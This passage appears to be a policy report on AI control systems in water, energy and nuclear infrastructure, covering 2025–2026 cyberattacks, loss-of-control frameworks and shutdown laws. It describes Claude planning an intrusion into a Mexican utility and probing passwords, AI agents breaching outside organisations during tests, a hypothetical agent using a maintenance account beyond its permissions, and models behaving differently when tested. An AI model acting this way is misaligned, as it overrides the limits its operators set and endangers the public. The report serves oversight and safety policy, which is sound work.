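On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national computer security team, describes how the attackers used default passwords to reach the farms' controllers and damage their software. Grid companies lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection and control relays, so a simple protective device is a reliable last defence only if attackers can't reach it.

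The physical effects were greater at a heat and power plant serving 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that the attackers entered through a private mobile data network that let any connected devices communicate with each other. They shut down a steam turbine and the treatment system for the plant's process water. Operators responded quickly, and customers kept their heating. At a larger plant, security software blocked malware designed to destroy data.

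*Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The damaged controllers were conventional equipment, and the attackers didn't need AI to log in to them with default passwords, though they could have used it to write some of their malware.

The FBI and its partner agencies reported that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting industrial controllers in the United States since at least March 2026. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software on controllers reachable from the internet. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), a summary of research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that this made their traffic look like an engineer's normal session.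 Software trained to spot unusual traffic might therefore miss it. The FBI's technical description of the attacks includes no use of AI.

A larger wave of attacks hit water utilities in July. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) dates the Minnesota attacks to 26 and 27 July, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports attacks on nine systems in Michigan. The FBI had reports from at least seven states, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Unnamed sources told CBS News that the number was higher (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

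The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of exposed controllers, which locked operators out. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and some told customers to boil their water. Two Iran-linked groups claimed the Minnesota attack, but the FBI's public notice on the July attacks didn't name an attacker. WaterWorld describes no role for AI as a tool or a target, and the attack method didn't require it.

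AI played a central part in an attack on the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files recovered from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data.

After the attacker had entered the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the industrial systems. It identified the server as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. It then tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

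Dragos sells security for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its conclusions are fairly restrained. Claude used publicly known techniques and showed no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment, but it completed in hours work that would normally take days or weeks. An ordinary password barrier stopped it in this case. The shorter warning time matters more for a utility that relies on staff to notice an intrusion in the office network and isolate the pumps before the attacker reaches them.

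The attacks in Poland and the United States damaged conventional equipment. They show that intruders can silence alarms and falsify displays, but they provide no evidence of how an AI controller would respond to the false data.

### When the AI exceeds its authority

The controller at Yokkaichi can only set two valves, so it has little scope to exceed its authority. A language-model agent with passwords and general software tools has much more. If a utility tells such an agent to cut pumping costs, and the agent finds a maintenance account that lets it lower the tank's minimum level, it might use the account even though nobody meant to give it that power. Intrusion-detection software could miss this, because the agent already has legitimate access to the network.

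AI developers' own agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests. Summaries of the two incidents describe intrusions into computer systems and don't mention pumps, breakers or other physical equipment, but this doesn't rule out that a control system was exposed.

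Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, examine how governments and developers could respond to more serious cases. Their RAND report defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. It finds gaps at three stages:

- **Detection.** Experts don't agree on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test from how it behaves in use.
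- **Escalation.** No clear threshold determines when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, especially if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Numerical thresholds trigger energy emergency alerts on the Texas grid. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and practise escalation protocols, but they don't propose an equivalent threshold for escalation. A plant's owner could choose a simpler trigger, such as any attempt by the AI to change a device outside its approved list. That would catch the agent in the tank example at its first attempt, as long as separate equipment records and blocks the command.

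Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An agent that let one tank run low would cause a deviation, while one that caused a long regional blackout might count as bounded. The boundaries are deliberately approximate, so they can help set priorities but are too imprecise for setting alarms.

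Stix and colleagues put more weight on limits that owners can impose now, without knowing why an AI might misbehave. They recommend examining three things:

- **Deployment context**: where the AI works, what it is for, and which other systems its failure could affect. The tank supplies a hospital, so the stakes are high.
- **Affordances**: what the AI's surroundings allow it to do. The pumping agent needs a connection to the pump's settings, but not to the maintenance account.
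- **Permissions**: what the owner authorises it to do with that access. It may choose when to pump, but not change the minimum level.

These limits would also help if an outsider took over the agent, because the attacker would gain only the agent's narrow powers. They don't help if a permitted action is itself dangerous, such as turning off a pump at the wrong moment, so the independent float switch is still necessary.

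Stix and colleagues also argue that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because AI systems will gain more access and engineers can't guarantee that no malfunction will ever occur. The argument is theoretical, and they give no probability for any particular scenario. They recommend emergency plans that are easy to put into action. That recommendation doesn't depend on the argument, since an ordinary software fault could require the same plan.

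### The cost of disconnecting the AI

The July 2026 attacks showed what happens when utilities suddenly lose automation. At Braham, Minnesota, the well and treatment plant shut down until operators restored service. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost automated controls or communications but kept water and wastewater services running by hand. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains that many utilities have small staffs and rely on remote connections to monitor distant pumps and tanks. If an AI also schedules those pumps, disconnecting it leaves a small staff with even more to do by hand.

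An owner who suspects that an AI has been compromised has to decide whether to disconnect it before the facts are clear. Suppose that a compromised AI would do 100 units of harm if left connected, and that disconnecting it would prevent all of that harm. At a well-prepared utility, disconnecting it does 5 units of harm through overtime and lost efficiency, so it is worthwhile once the probability of compromise exceeds 5%. At a utility without enough trained staff, disconnecting it might leave whole districts without water and do 60 units of harm. Its managers would have to wait until the probability exceeded 60%, which gives an attacker or a misbehaving AI more time to do damage.

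The owner can make disconnecting the AI less disruptive by keeping conventional automation ready before an emergency, so that workers don't have to go to every pump. In government guidance on isolating vital systems, issued during the July attacks, CISA and its foreign partners similarly asked operators to prepare manual or alternative control paths. The alternative path needs its own accounts and trustworthy readings. If it shares passwords or sensors with the AI, the same attacker may control both.

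## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

Few laws specify when an AI controller at a grid, waterworks or plant must be off. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will require that people can stop certain AI systems used in energy and water supply. In the United States, a Montana bill originally required disabling the AI and returning to human control, but legislators replaced this with a requirement to write a risk management policy. Government agencies provide the most detailed instructions, but these are voluntary.

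### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III's list of these systems includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't mention chemical plants, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not be high-risk on this ground. A separate part of the Act covers AI in the safety components of certain regulated products.

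The Act defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Suppose a European water company uses an AI controller to run the tank in the earlier examples. If the AI lets the tank run low, the water may become unsafe to drink, so the AI seems to fit the second part of the definition.

But recital 55, part of the Act's introduction, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure. A vendor could therefore argue that a controller that runs the pumps isn't a safety component, because it is part of normal operation. Relying on that argument would be risky, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

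A listed system is also exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares information for a human decision. A system that forecasts water demand might qualify, but one whose recommendations operators usually follow would be less likely to.

For high-risk systems, three articles matter most in an emergency:

- **Article 9** requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the vendor, must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance.
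- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to faults and to attacks such as data poisoning. Backup plans are one way to achieve robustness.

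Article 14 requires a way to stop the AI, but not a way to keep the water flowing afterwards. If the AI halts while the pump is off, the tank keeps draining. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as an option. Articles 9, 14 and 15 set no time limit for returning control to operators and don't explicitly require drills. A careful provider would address both the time limit and the drills under Article 9.

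The utility must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, so operators should not have to phone for permission to stop the AI, as some at Yokkaichi had to. It must suspend use if the system presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. The provider then has up to 15 days to notify the authorities in most cases, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

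These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

The effects of the delay may last longer than 16 months. Under the Act's transitional rule, systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A private utility could therefore install an AI controller in 2027 and run it for years without these safeguards.

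South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It treats AI in energy supply, drinking-water production and nuclear facilities as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies must have a risk management plan and human supervision for such systems, but the act sets no time limit for returning control to people.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

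The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is mainly a limit on government. It allows state and local authorities to restrict the lawful use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest. But the bill that Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced also had a section on critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI. The organisation using the AI had to:

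- be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time"
- consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause
- test, and review every year, a policy that included a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI.

Legislators removed all of this. The text the Montana Legislature passed requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The operator writes the policy after the AI is running, with no deadline for doing so. The law sets no penalty and does not require the operator to test or review the policy or to report incidents. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

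The enacted law also covers fewer AI systems. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that the law applies to 22 categories of facility, including power plants and water systems, but only if the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The law doesn't define "consequential decision". It exempts conversational tools that make recommendations, as long as their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. The grid assistant in the CSIRO scenario, whose advice led a tired operator to switch off the wrong equipment, might therefore be exempt.

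The amendment changed what the state can easily regulate. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as a compelling public interest. The enacted law lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still pass a shutdown rule, but its defenders would have to show that the rule met the test.

Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) says the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, but its headline still wrongly describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns". *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), from the Mackinac Center, a free-market research group, also wrongly says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review.

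### Other American states

No other state appears to have enacted either version. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* resembles Montana's final text but is slightly stricter. It would require the operator's policy to conform to a recognised framework, not just consider it, and to be in place before the AI starts or within a reasonable period afterwards. The bill has no shutdown duty. According to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by mid-August.

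The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) would have placed no duty on infrastructure operators. It mentioned a risk management policy only as an example of something the state could have good reason to require. The same is true of the model bill in the *Right to Compute Act* from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. The House passed the New Hampshire bill, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

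A South Carolina bill also appears to follow Montana's law, according to the Mackinac Center. Since the Center misdescribed that law, its comparison doesn't show whether the bill includes a shutdown duty.

California legislators have considered stricter rules. A 2025 bill would have required a person to approve any action proposed by AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure, with some exceptions, according to a California Assembly analysis. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that the bill stalled in the Assembly and that its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced another for electricity and gas utilities.

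According to a California Senate analysis, the new bill would have required that qualified staff be able to override the AI and that a person approve every high-risk output. It covered control-room actions such as changing set points, valves, alarms and interlocks. If a controller adjusted a set point every five minutes and each change counted as high-risk, someone would have had to approve 288 changes a day. Few people could examine that many carefully, so staff might have started approving changes without checking them properly.

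A later version of the bill would require the state's utility regulator to write standards, including rules on human review, according to the California Legislature's *Energy* analysis. The bill's sponsors were labour unions, including several that represent utility workers. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May.

Illinois has passed a law with firm deadlines, but it applies to developers of the largest AI models. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that these developers must tell the state about potentially harmful incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must have an independent audit every year. One sponsor cited the use of AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. The law could apply to the developer of a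 language model that a utility uses, but probably not to a small, specialised controller like Yokogawa's.

### Grid and nuclear regulators

NERC's reliability standards bind the main operators of the North American grid. They assign duties by function, regardless of what software a control room uses. For example, a company must staff real-time operating positions that involve reliability tasks with NERC-certified people, so it could not leave such a position to an AI controller.

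One standard comes close to a fallback test for AI by requiring operators to have a plan for losing their main control centre and to be able to switch fully to backup functions within two hours. They must test the plan every year and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. But a backup centre may use the same AI model as the main one, so a company could pass the test without showing that it can operate without AI.

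NERC requires companies to report a successful cyberattack on important grid systems within an hour of identifying it. Companies must report an AI error that involves no attacker only if it leads to an event on a separate list, such as a large loss of supply or the loss of all monitoring or control at a control centre for 30 minutes. An error that an operator corrects in time might therefore go unreported, although reports of such errors would help others estimate how often AI controllers fail.

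At existing US nuclear power plants, federal rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that may affect the reactor's power level can operate only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. A learned controller that moved control rods by itself would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of AI use, from providing information to fully autonomous operation. The NRC expects regulatory scrutiny to increase with autonomy. The levels describe how a system normally works and don't determine whether it should have less authority once an emergency begins.

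### Advice from CISA and NIST

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is more specific than any of these laws about handing back control, but it is not binding. Its main recommendations are to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and add AI failures to safety and incident plans.

The agencies want to limit AI's active control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest requiring a person to intervene at set points, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. The AI can still make small changes when conditions are stable. For emergencies that last only seconds, the design also needs an automatic fallback.

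Much of the guidance concerns what owners should demand from vendors:

- Contracts should specify when AI features can be disabled, and give the operator control over this.
- Vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Owners should ask whether the product works on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
- Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.

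These terms would have made the deployments at Yokkaichi and Fadhili easier to assess, since the published accounts contain little about failures. But a small water utility may have too little bargaining power to get such terms, and voluntary guidance doesn't give it more.

CISA and its partners also note that current international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing, not operational technology. NIST's planned guidance for infrastructure could fill some of this gap. Sheh and Stanley write that it will address *graceful degradation*, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One of their examples is an AI system that reduces its own role in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors.

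NIST's *Concept Note* from April 2026 contains no draft requirements. The finished guidance will be voluntary, but it could influence the policies companies write under Montana's law, which refers them to NIST's framework.

### The requirements compared

| Text | Duty to switch off | Duty to test the fallback | Numerical thresholds | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People must be able to stop the AI; users must suspend it if it presents a serious risk | Not explicit | Provider sets its own | Usually within 15 days; two for serious, irreversible infrastructure disruption |
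| Montana, as introduced | Ability to disable the AI within a "reasonable" time | Yes, with yearly review of the policy | None | None |
| Montana, as enacted | None | None | None | None |
| Ohio bill | None | None | None | None |
| NERC standards | None specific to AI | Yearly test of backup control-centre functions | Two hours to switch to the backup | One hour for successful cyberattacks |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Advises a way to revert to conventional or manual control | Advises testing the AI, but is less clear about the fallback | Owner sets its own | Advises adding AI to incident plans |

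None of these texts sets a numerical threshold at which an AI controller must give up control. That is partly reasonable, because a safe limit for a tank doesn't apply to a power line. But regulators could require each owner to set thresholds and show how it chose them. Texas uses numerical thresholds for reserves and frequency in energy emergencies, so grid operators are familiar with the approach.

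### Should an off switch be mandatory?

A law requiring an off switch would establish, before a crisis, that operators have the authority to stop the AI. It would also protect people who have no say in whether the AI is installed. A utility that cuts staff and lets its fallback deteriorate keeps the savings, while its customers and neighbouring grids bear much of the harm if the AI fails. Careful owners would need to change little, since operators at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres can already turn the AI off.

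The main practical objection is that switching off the AI can do harm, as it would at the understaffed water utility described earlier. Such a utility would have a legal off switch but could rarely use it safely. An attacker who gained access to the switch could also use it. In a collapse as fast as the one in Spain and Portugal, nobody would have time to decide whether to press it.

Another objection is that keeping a fallback ready takes equipment, drills and staff, and the cost may deter small utilities from using AI that would make their service safer. Zolnikov, whose bill originally contained the shutdown duty, told a reporter that most states' approach to AI regulation was "unfair to business".

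These objections are stronger against a law that requires only an off switch than against Montana's original bill, which also required a tested plan for running the facility without the AI. A utility that had passed such a test could switch off the AI at the first serious doubt. The plan would cost money, but much of it would go to manual skills and backup equipment that the utility would need in a cyberattack anyway.

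The original wording still had two weaknesses. It required a return to human control even when only a conventional controller could act in time, and it didn't define "reasonable". In the water tank example, the fallback may have minutes or only seconds to start the pump, depending on the water level when the AI stops.

A better rule would let control pass to an automatic fallback or a person, and require the owner to work out how much time each process allows for the handover. If the tank's fallback needs a minute to take over, the AI must not let the level drop below 2.36 m while the pump is off. An inspector could check this in a drill by switching off the AI at that level, with the independent float switch still in service, and timing how long the pump takes to receive its start command.
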